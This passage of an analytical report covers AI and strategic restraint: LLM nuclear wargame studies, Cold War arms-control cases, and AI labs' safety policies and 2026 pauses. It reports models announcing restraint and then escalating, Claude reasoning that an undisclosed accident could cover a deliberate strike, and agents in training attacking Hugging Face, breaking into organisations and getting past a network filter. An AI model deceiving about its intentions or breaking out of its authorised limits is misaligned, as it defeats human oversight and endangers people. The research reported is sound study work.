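Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to help build only successors that carry the same guarantee. But if each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing the guarantee on intact, the chance that it survived ten generations would be only about 60 per cent. An automatic penalty covering weapons and data centres could also apply if the United States began building replacements that were not subject to it. But someone would have to detect those replacements, which brings back the problem of secret projects.

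If a guarantee did pass reliably from one generation of AI to the next, people might be unable to correct it. Safety researchers often regard the ability to change an AI system's goals as essential for preventing accidents, and this mechanism would deliberately weaken that ability. A badly written rule about sovereignty might stop every future system from helping a country under attack. A government could also use the same technology to keep itself in power permanently by building AI that would never help anyone remove it.

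A temporary guarantee would limit that danger. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may need reassurance only until they catch up or the balance of power otherwise changes. The two governments could agree on a ten-year guarantee that continued only if both renewed it. But if China was still far behind in the ninth year and expected Washington to let the guarantee lapse, it would again have a reason to attack before its position got worse.

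## How AI in military decisions changes signals in a crisis

Inspections and guarantees take years to arrange, but a crisis may be over in days. A government that wants to show restraint during a crisis has to do it mainly through how it moves its forces. It can slow its ships down, pull them back, or give its rival three days to answer a demand instead of three hours. Each step is a costly signal because it gives up some military advantage. It also gives the rival time to check whether it has misread the situation.

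The signal works only if the rival notices it, understands it and believes that the other government ordered it. Machines that act or advise on either side can interfere with all three.

### Speed, misreading and doubt

Suppose two navies send armed drones to a disputed reef, and the drones respond to each other every two seconds. If officers need ten minutes to see what is happening and order a halt, the drones will already have made 300 moves. A commander who planned to go slowly would appear to have rushed into a fight.

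A machine may also detect a signal without understanding it. A drone that sorts ships by speed and heading could record that a destroyer had slowed without recognising that the captain was offering a way to de-escalate. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) predicts that machines will be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict.

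RAND also ran a wargame with AI and autonomous systems, in which the machines' speed led to unintended escalation. To signal resolve, players changed how freely their systems could act on their own. In principle, a state could show restraint by putting its drones back under close human control, but a rival would find the change hard to see because it is in software. The study was exploratory, and a single game can show that fast machines might cause accidental escalation, but not how often.

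When a drone fires, its owner may have ordered the shot, the drone may have malfunctioned, or an enemy may have tampered with it. Many experts cited in another RAND paper worried that an adversary could subvert even very capable AI by hacking it, corrupting its training data or manipulating its inputs.

A retreat can be just as ambiguous. Suppose that withdrawing crewed ships would raise a rival's estimate of the chance of restraint from 50 to 80 per cent, like the imperfect signal in the earlier example. Now suppose the ships are autonomous and ignore orders half the time, and that when they ignore orders they are as likely to withdraw as to stay. The same withdrawal should then raise the estimate only to 65 per cent.

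### Crisis games between language models

Armed forces are also starting to use language models, the systems behind chatbots, for analysis and advice. Researchers have tested how these models behave when they make a country's decisions in a simulated crisis.

In an early study, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented nations (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model generated the consequences. All five showed some initial escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were still more common, and nuclear attacks were rare.

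*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a two-move wargame between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or only state the team's decision. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds and preferences.

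Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London tested the newer GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model predicted its rival's next move, announced its intention, and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement, and both sides moved at the same time. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns.

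GPT-5.2 and Claude did roughly what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but at levels from a nuclear test to a limited nuclear strike, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see this record but did not adapt to it.

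In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 promised restraint and mostly held back. The other models treated its promises as credible, took advantage of its restraint, and beat it in all four games. Its game against a copy of itself lasted the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. That is only one game, but it fits the trust dilemma, in which holding back works if the other side does the same.

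Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. It won six of its eight games with a time limit, often by escalating sharply near the end. In one game, it built a record of restraint over 18 turns and then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, where Gemini had predicted a conventional attack.

Rivals de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as strikes. No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. The most conciliatory choice any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of choices.

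### How the rules shaped the results

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) notes that experiments of this kind produced alarming headlines. But Payne's rules gave the models strong reasons to escalate. Each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The scoring did not reward avoiding war. Under these rules, a side that believed its rival's promise of restraint mainly learned that it could safely advance.

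The briefings may explain why no model tried even a symbolic gesture. The scoring doesn't, because such a gesture would have lost a model hardly any more territory than returning to the starting positions. Models were warned in one briefing that appearing weak would make allies defect, and in another that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". The deadline games included the most frightening briefings, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the briefings.

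The game is also a poor test of whether a signal can calm a crisis as it happens. According to Payne's appendix, each side saw the other's announcement only on the following turn, after both had acted. An announcement could therefore build or damage a reputation, but it couldn't stop the rival's move that turn.

Payne built in doubt about whether an act was deliberate. Once a side reached nuclear-level actions, each action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally moving one to three steps up the escalation ladder. Only that side knew the escalation was accidental. It could say so publicly, but some models saw an advantage in keeping quiet. Claude reasoned that an accident its rival didn't know about might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move.

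A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents could only escalate the conflict, whereas a real order might also fail to reach a missile crew and make a state look more restrained than it was. The objection matters because in two of the three cases where models reached all-out nuclear war, an accident pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the extreme action it had chosen.

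### Later tests with different answers

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a bitter border dispute. They expected similar escalation, but in their first game the two sides held nuclear demonstrations and avoided war. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, also reports simulations in which escalation often stayed limited and the most common results were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining.

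A much larger test by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, replaced the game with multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models answered versions of them about 380,000 times. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

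In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision in which launching a nuclear weapon guaranteed victory over an opponent that couldn't retaliate. The instructions told the models that their leaders expected to win, and didn't mention civilians. Five of the nine launched in most runs of every version.

All three of the studies in the table below used GPT-5.2, and its behaviour varied enormously between them.

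| Study | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | A long crisis with a rival leader | Reached the level of a nuclear strike or beyond in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | A crisis that the side behind at the end would lose | Reached that level in all 8 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advice to a real country, chosen from a short list | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of crisis answers |
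| Touchent | A guaranteed win by nuclear attack | Launched in 93–100% of runs, depending on the version |

The setting mattered at least as much as the model. Even when Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

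The models' advice also varied by country. They recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn that this isn't necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Even so, knowing which model a rival had bought would not be enough for a government to predict the advice that rival would get.

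Predicting what a model will do might even require knowing which language it reasons in. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in English about an attack it didn't need in order to win, the model attacked in 93 per cent of runs. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, it attacked in 37 per cent.

### What games can show about governments

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A language model is therefore more likely to write an assessment for a leader than to give the order to use them. None of these tests shows how often a leader would follow the model's advice, or how a team of advisers would argue with it. Jensen and colleagues also have no human experts' answers to compare with the models', so their results can't show that a model is more warlike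 than the officials it would advise.

The multiple-choice format can hide restraint as well as aggression. In the arms control scenarios, models could only cooperate or refuse, and two of the eight refused about 70 per cent of the time. The researchers then added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions. Models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions, which is probably where a real diplomat would start too.

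Simulations are more useful for finding weaknesses than for predicting wars. They have shown that a model can seem cautious until someone adds a deadline, and that its advice can change even when the crisis hasn't. An army therefore has good reason to test the exact system it plans to use, with its own instructions and documents. Wargames can also change their players' minds. Proud Prophet, an American wargame in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that shocked its participants. It helped move American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025).

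### Could AI make a crisis calmer?

AI might help leaders show restraint by giving earlier and more accurate warning of an attack. Suppose an attack would take 30 minutes to arrive and human analysts would need 15 minutes to recognise it. A system that recognised it in one minute would give leaders 14 more minutes to check for a mistake or call the rival. Leaders would not get this extra time if the armed forces used it to fire back sooner.

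Accurate warning also helps only if people use it well. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports that the ship's Aegis system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. The system later corrected itself, but the crew kept relying on the first identification. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged that the plane was civilian, but he didn't share his view because he thought Aegis was better at identifying aircraft than he was.

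Suppose a warning system mistakes one airliner in 100 for a military aircraft, and so does an officer who works from separate evidence. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about only one airliner in 10,000. If the officer trusts the system instead, both will be wrong about one in 100.

The other hope is that a machine would give calmer advice than frightened people. Payne's games provide some evidence for this. In a crisis where each side feared a first strike, Claude wrote that both might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate. In another game, it described an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" but then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, on the grounds that backing down would invite challenges from every rival. A model that can explain the security dilemma will therefore not necessarily advise a way out of it.

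A government could try to make its AI adviser more cautious, and Touchent's results suggest that small changes to the instructions might be enough. But small changes could also undo the caution. A rival could not easily tell whether the adviser was cautious, so even good advice might do little to reassure the rival until it saw the resulting actions.

### Keeping signals readable

Requiring human approval for major actions would slow a crisis down. A state could let its drones stop or withdraw on their own, but require an officer's order before they fired, crossed a border or approached a rival's ships. More of the drones' errors would then be mistaken stops or withdrawals, which would look like caution to a rival. But approval alone isn't enough, since human officers were in charge of the USS Vincennes when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The officer also needs time and some evidence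 that doesn't come from the AI system.

A rival can see how long a response took, but not whether an officer approved it. A response that comes within two seconds is too fast for anyone to have considered it. A pause of an hour gives someone time to consider the response and both sides a chance to talk, though it doesn't prove that anyone considered it.

Autonomous craft could carry a flag, a light or a radio signal to show that they have no crew. Other captains would then know not to expect them to understand a gesture, and might treat a near-collision as a software fault. But markings would also show an enemy which craft it can sink without killing anyone, and RAND's wargame suggested that crewed systems may already be better at deterring attacks. A state could also mark a remotely piloted craft as autonomous and blame its software for an attack. Governments could make that excuse less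 useful by agreeing that a state is responsible for whatever its machines do, but this wouldn't show whether the attack was intended.

Shoker and colleagues discuss an "international autonomous incidents agreement", an idea from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for military systems, especially at sea and in the air. The agreement would aim to reduce accidental escalation and make it clearer how far humans had intended a machine's actions. Even with such an agreement, a state could give the same explanation after an incident whether or not it was true. The explanation would be easier to believe if the state also withdrew similar drones from the area for a month, because a state planning to attack would lose more by withdrawing them than one that wasn't.

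Leaders also need to know that a message is real. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender. A secure hotline makes such forgeries less dangerous, but only if someone answers it. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. One explanation was that Chinese officers try above all to avoid blame for a mistake. Fear of blame could be stronger after an incident with an autonomous weapon, because an officer who answered might have to admit that he didn't know why his own side had fired.

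## What happened when stronger states held back before

Models and simulated crises can only suggest how a rival might respond to restraint. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up, or offered to give up, weapons that the other feared. Four of these cases provide a rough test of how rivals respond, because they differ in who was ahead, what that side gave up, whether its rival could verify this, how the rival responded and how long the restraint lasted.

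### An offer from the only nuclear power

Until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not use them against the Soviet Union, and in 1946 it offered to put the technology under international control. Advisers to Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, drew up the plan and described it in the Department of State's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) as "a place to begin" rather than a final scheme.

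HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes a passage in which the advisers saw no prospect of security in a ban that relied only on inspectors. They wanted an international authority to do the dangerous work itself, from mining uranium to running the plants that could make material for bombs. Inspectors would then not have to guess why a country was running such a plant, because any national plant would break the rules. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that the authority would also do advanced research, since staff who only enforced rules might not recognise new threats.

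President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) calls the proposal revolutionary, but it failed. Baruch had added a condition that no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but Moscow wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and set up controls afterwards.

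Baruch's plan and the Soviet plan put inspection and disarmament in opposite orders, and either order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own project while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could confirm that the Soviets weren't building any. Even if both sides had kept their word, American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb, while Soviet scientists would not yet have made one.

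A more generous offer might have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and when foreign ministers met in Moscow that December, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The United States also did little to reassure the Soviets. Two weeks after Baruch's speech, it exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll.

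The United States also held back in the sense that it never attacked the Soviet Union while it was the only country with nuclear weapons. But by later official figures, it had only nine bombs in 1946 and 170 in 1949. Nine could not have defeated the Soviet Union, so in the early years Stalin could not tell whether the United States was choosing not to attack or was too weak to win.

### Biological weapons and a false promise

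On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The country destroyed its stockpile by 1973. It could do without these weapons because its nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons would be much use in a war. Biological weapons were also cheap enough for weaker countries to build, so the United States would gain if fewer countries wanted them.

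The Soviet Union appeared to follow when it signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but it then greatly expanded its own programme in secret. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible.

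Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. They assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme better. Alibek changed his mind in December 1991, about 20 years after the Americans had given up their weapons, when he toured their former sites and found no sign of a weapons programme.

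The Soviet Union didn't follow Nixon in giving up biological weapons, but his decision hadn't depended on that. The United States could still use its nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it had lost little of military value. For the same reason, the decision was a weak signal of American intentions, because a hostile government with a large nuclear arsenal might also have given up biological weapons it didn't need.

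### Thirty years without national missile defences

Neither superpower was clearly ahead overall in 1972, when they agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles. *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (Boese, 2002) explains that if either built a nationwide defence, the other would add missiles to overwhelm it, and the race might never end.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to each defend their capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site per country. The United States had 1,054 long-range missiles on land, so even if every interceptor around Moscow had destroyed one, more than 950 would have got through.

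The two governments could check most of this from a distance. They agreed to rely on satellites and other "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with them or hide things from them. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards, because a large radar inland might help guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American satellites spotted a Soviet radar far inland, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Moscow insisted for six years that the radar was legal, then admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to tear it down.

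Either side could leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing the danger from terrorists and hostile states with missiles. The United States left on 13 June 2002. Thirty-one members of the House of Representatives sued him, arguing that a president could not end a treaty alone, but a judge dismissed the case.

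Russia had claimed for years that an American national missile defence would start a new arms race, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense* (2002). Yet Moscow said little when the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Boese suggests two reasons: Vladimir Putin wanted closer ties with Washington, and Russian officials didn't expect a working American defence soon. Russia's defence minister called the defence "virtual". The Pentagon planned to have six silos in Alaska by September 2004, including one spare. Three weeks before the withdrawal, Bush and Putin had also signed a treaty to cut each side's deployed long-range warheads by nearly two-thirds within about ten years.

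Russia's mild response did not last. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons that could evade missile defences, including the Poseidon torpedo, and blamed the American withdrawal for them. A government that drops its restraint and sees no reaction in the first year may therefore have misjudged the consequences.

### Gorbachev's troop cuts

In the late 1980s, the Soviet Union had a weak economy but far more tanks and troops in Europe than NATO. In *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)* (1988), Gorbachev promised to cut his armed forces by 500,000 within two years, whatever the West did. He said he would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev to Cut Troops* (1988) reported that, when asked that day whether he wanted anything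 in return, he said he hoped the Americans and Europeans would "also take certain steps".

Sceptics had good questions about the Soviet cuts. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* pointed out that the Soviet Union had about 5.1 million people under arms and would still have more than twice as many as the United States after the cuts. The Soviet Union was also running short of recruits, and might dismiss construction workers instead of combat troops. But the cuts fell heavily on the forces that an invasion would need. According to one estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, Gorbachev was removing a tenth of the troops in the three countries but more than 40 per cent of the tank divisions in Eastern Europe. Losing those divisions would harm an aggressor more than it would harm a peaceful state, which is Kydd's condition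 for a convincing signal.

American intelligence agencies then counted the Soviet forces that left. The table gives their figures for 1 September 1989, roughly halfway through the two years, from the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989).

| Cut | Promised | Done |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks in Eastern Europe | 5,300 | Up to 2,800 |
| Tank divisions in Eastern Europe | 6 | 3 |
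| Tanks in Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union | 10,000 | About 1,600 |
| Artillery in the same area | 8,500 | About 1,400 |
| Combat aircraft in the same area | 800 | About 530 |

The third figure is low because many tanks had only moved from Eastern Europe to bases in the western Soviet Union, where they replaced older ones. Soviet officials had said all the tanks from Eastern Europe would be destroyed or converted, but the agencies found they weren't being destroyed. Some of the remaining artillery battalions were also growing from 18 guns to 24. Even so, the agencies judged that the withdrawal was real and that a surprise attack on NATO would become much harder.

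The United States was slow to respond. President-elect George H. W. Bush told Gorbachev he needed time to review the issues, and the two did not meet again until December 1989. Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, opposed an early summit because he thought the good feeling would make the West relax. Italy's defence minister complained that parliaments were already becoming "infected with the sense of diminished threat". The National Security Archive (2018), which published the documents, argues that Bush's caution delayed arms reductions by at least a year.

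That judgement relies on Soviet records that Bush couldn't see. In December 1988, no tanks had left, and two weeks earlier American analysts had predicted that Moscow might pass off a reorganisation as a cut. Waiting a few months for evidence was reasonable. Waiting was harder to justify by September 1989, when half the tanks Moscow had promised to withdraw from Eastern Europe had gone.

Gorbachev made his military cuts harder for Western analysts to judge by keeping secret how much the Soviet Union was still spending. He told colleagues in November 1988 that it spent over twice as much as the United States on its military, but he refused to publish the figures because he feared they would ruin his new foreign policy.

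Gorbachev's successors could also have reversed course. Anger in the armed forces contributed to the failed coup against him in August 1991. But by then the communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen, and Soviet tanks could not have returned without an invasion. A 1990 treaty also limited tanks and artillery on both sides and let each side inspect the other. It held until Russia suspended its part in 2007. Gorbachev's restraint therefore lasted beyond the breakup of the Soviet Union in December 1991. He had not meant to give up that much, and a leader in AI might fear a similar result.

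### Can a strong state bind itself?

Gorbachev's cuts and Nixon's decision were unilateral. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that a dominant state can reassure others better by joining institutions that limit what it can do. He studied the settlements after major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. The winner of such a war can dominate the weaker states, abandon them, or offer them a bargain. In the bargain, the winner accepts limits on its power and gives the others a say. In return, they accept its leadership and don't band together against it.

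After 1945 the United States made this bargain with Western Europe and Japan through alliances such as NATO and through economic institutions. Ikenberry thinks American democracy helped, because allies could see how decisions were made and lobby the people who made them. He also thinks institutions become harder to leave over time, as armies train together and companies plan around the rules.

In Ikenberry's argument, the winner agrees to restraint because it expects to become weaker. Suppose domination would be worth 10 a year for ten years, then only 2 a year for the next 20 as other countries recovered, for a total of 140. A fair order worth 6 a year for all 30 years would total 180, so the winner would do better by holding back. But a decisive strategic advantage is by definition one that its holder can keep. If domination stayed worth 10 a year, it would total 300, and the winner would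 have no selfish reason to accept the bargain. The argument therefore gives much more reason to hope for restraint when a lead in AI is temporary than when it is permanent.

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power, doubt that institutions restrain strong states at all. John Mearsheimer argued in 1994 that institutions mostly reflect the interests of the great powers and have little influence of their own. Randall Schweller, reviewing Ikenberry's book, argued that the order after 1945 owed much to the Soviet threat, since the United States needed allies against Moscow. The US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 fits the realist view well, because the United States kept the treaty while it faced a superpower and left when Russia was weak.

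But NATO survived the end of the Soviet threat, which many realists had not expected, and the missile treaty lasted more than a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. Institutions seem to make changing course harder but not impossible. A more serious problem with applying Ikenberry's argument to AI is that his best examples involve America's friends. Western Europe and Japan accepted American leadership partly because it protected them from Moscow. China has no comparable reason to accept it. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the only American plan among these cases that would have bound both rivals to a powerful institution.

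### Why some restraint lasted

Restraint was easier to believe when the rival could see it from a distance. Satellites could find tanks and radars but could not show what scientists were growing in a laboratory. Even visible restraint took time to change minds, because officials also had to decide what it meant. Bush's advisers could see how many Soviet tanks were leaving and still suspect that Gorbachev only wanted time to recover.

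The steps in all four cases could have been undone, but how long that would have taken mattered more. The missile treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, and the first silos in Alaska were due more than two years after the withdrawal. Even then they could not have stopped a Russian attack, so Russia had time to respond. Gorbachev could have sent his tanks back west much sooner, until the revolutions of 1989 created a political barrier.

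The order of the steps also mattered. Baruch's plan failed partly because neither side would go first. The missile treaty avoided this problem by binding both sides on the same day. One-sided steps could also work quickly. On 27 September 1991, Bush announced that he would withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied with similar cuts eight days later. Neither asked for inspections first. But Gorbachev had mostly kept his promises for nearly three years by then, so a first offer between hostile states would probably get a slower reply.

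The size of the stronger state's lead may explain as much as any of this. The offer from a country with a nuclear monopoly failed, while the agreement between near equals lasted 30 years, which fits Patell and Guest's argument that a large lead makes promises hard to believe. But the near equals also had the weapons that were easiest to count, and four cases are too few to tell which advantage mattered more.

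### How AI differs from bombs, germs and tanks

AI changes faster than any of these weapons did. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb, while recent estimates put Chinese models only months behind American ones. Six months' notice of withdrawal seemed safe in a treaty on missile defences, but it is about as long as that lead. A country that left an AI treaty might have a much better model before the notice ran out. Faster development could also help, since rivals could exchange several small acts of restraint in the time Gorbachev took to move his tanks. But each side would have less time to check one step before deciding on the next.

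Private ownership is another difference. Nixon could order his own army to destroy its weapons, and the plants that Baruch offered to place under international control belonged to the US government. An AI version of Baruch's plan would have to take over data centres owned by companies, whose shareholders expect a profit from them. A country would also lose far more by giving up AI than the United States lost by giving up germ weapons, which would make the sacrifice more convincing but less likely. A company's customers and employees may notice a secret project, although Biopreparat shows that a civilian label can also hide one.

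Finally, an AI model is easier to copy and hide than a tank. Analysts could tell that the Soviet Union had stored tanks instead of scrapping them, but an official could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy in another building. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because a small sample can restart a programme.

The comparison with nuclear weapons works better for hardware. Scientists can't forget how to build a bomb, but they still need uranium or plutonium, which is why Acheson's advisers wanted to control the mines and processing plants. Large numbers of AI chips could play the same part. But AI developers keep learning to do more with fewer chips, whereas a bomb always needs a certain amount of material.

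## How AI companies have held back, and when they stopped

An AI company that holds back a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. How much its restraint reassures others depends on what it gives up, whether outsiders can check that it is holding back, and whether its competitors do the same.

### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It used the model for safety research instead of offering it to the public, according to its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*. Anthropic released Claude that month because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

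The delay lasted about a year, during which ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot with a mass audience. Anthropic had given up its chance to be first. CSET chose the release of large language models as one of its three case studies of costly signals. In CSET's terms, the delay looks like an instalment cost, because Anthropic lost possible customers each month and couldn't get that time back.

Competitors could hardly respond to the delay, since few people outside Anthropic knew what it was holding back. By the time the company explained the delay, ChatGPT had been public for more than three months and other developers were hurrying to catch up. Anthropic had been willing to hold back to avoid starting a race, but it joined once others had started one. Both Anthropic and OpenAI later wrote similar conditions, tied to what rivals do, into formal policies.

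### Promises that depend on competitors

A frontier developer's safety policy describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it would then need. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of ability that could create new risks of severe harm, including biological and chemical ones.

In April 2025 OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

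Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time, which is understandable because the clause could allow a large drop in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a competitor released a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the competitor. Other developers with similar clauses could follow, so the least careful company would set the minimum for the rest. The condition about overall risk should prevent much of that drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition. Outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had changed its requirements.

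Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote that it could not commit to the industry-wide measures alone. If one developer paused while others continued, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

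Anthropic acknowledged that keeping the pledge had not yet forced it to stop while others went on. It dropped the pledge because it expected that to happen.

The new policy still includes promises to delay "highly capable" models in some circumstances. For now, that term means models that could make two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. The promises don't cover the case in the last row of the table.

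| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
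| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to catch up, though not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is level with it or close behind | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's promises do not cover a close race, which is when the temptation to cut safety is strongest in models such as Armstrong and colleagues'. The promise about careful competitors is also fragile because it applies only if all of them are careful. If Anthropic had five competitors and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five would meet it would be about one in three.

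People disagree about how firm the old pledge was. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, one reader pointed out that an earlier account of such commitments had discussed escape clauses. Another replied that it would be odd to read a promise to delay as applying only if everyone else delayed too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic will still keep at least its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its competitors do.

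Outsiders can check some of this. Anthropic promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the dangers other developers' AI already creates, it must explain the comparison and get approval from both its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. But an outside review is required only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead, and admits it will often lack the information to be sure. Competitors therefore can't easily tell when the promise to delay applies. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the appendix on competitors.

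### What made companies stop in 2026

The table lists the main occasions in 2026 on which leading developers withheld a model or interrupted their work.

| When | What the company did | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | The model had found thousands of serious software flaws |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
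| Summer | Anthropic halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused riskier training for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| September | Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model | Meta had safety and security concerns |
| September | OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training had got past a network filter |
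| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both companies' pauses concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. During this training, an agent may discover that breaking into a computer helps it score well.

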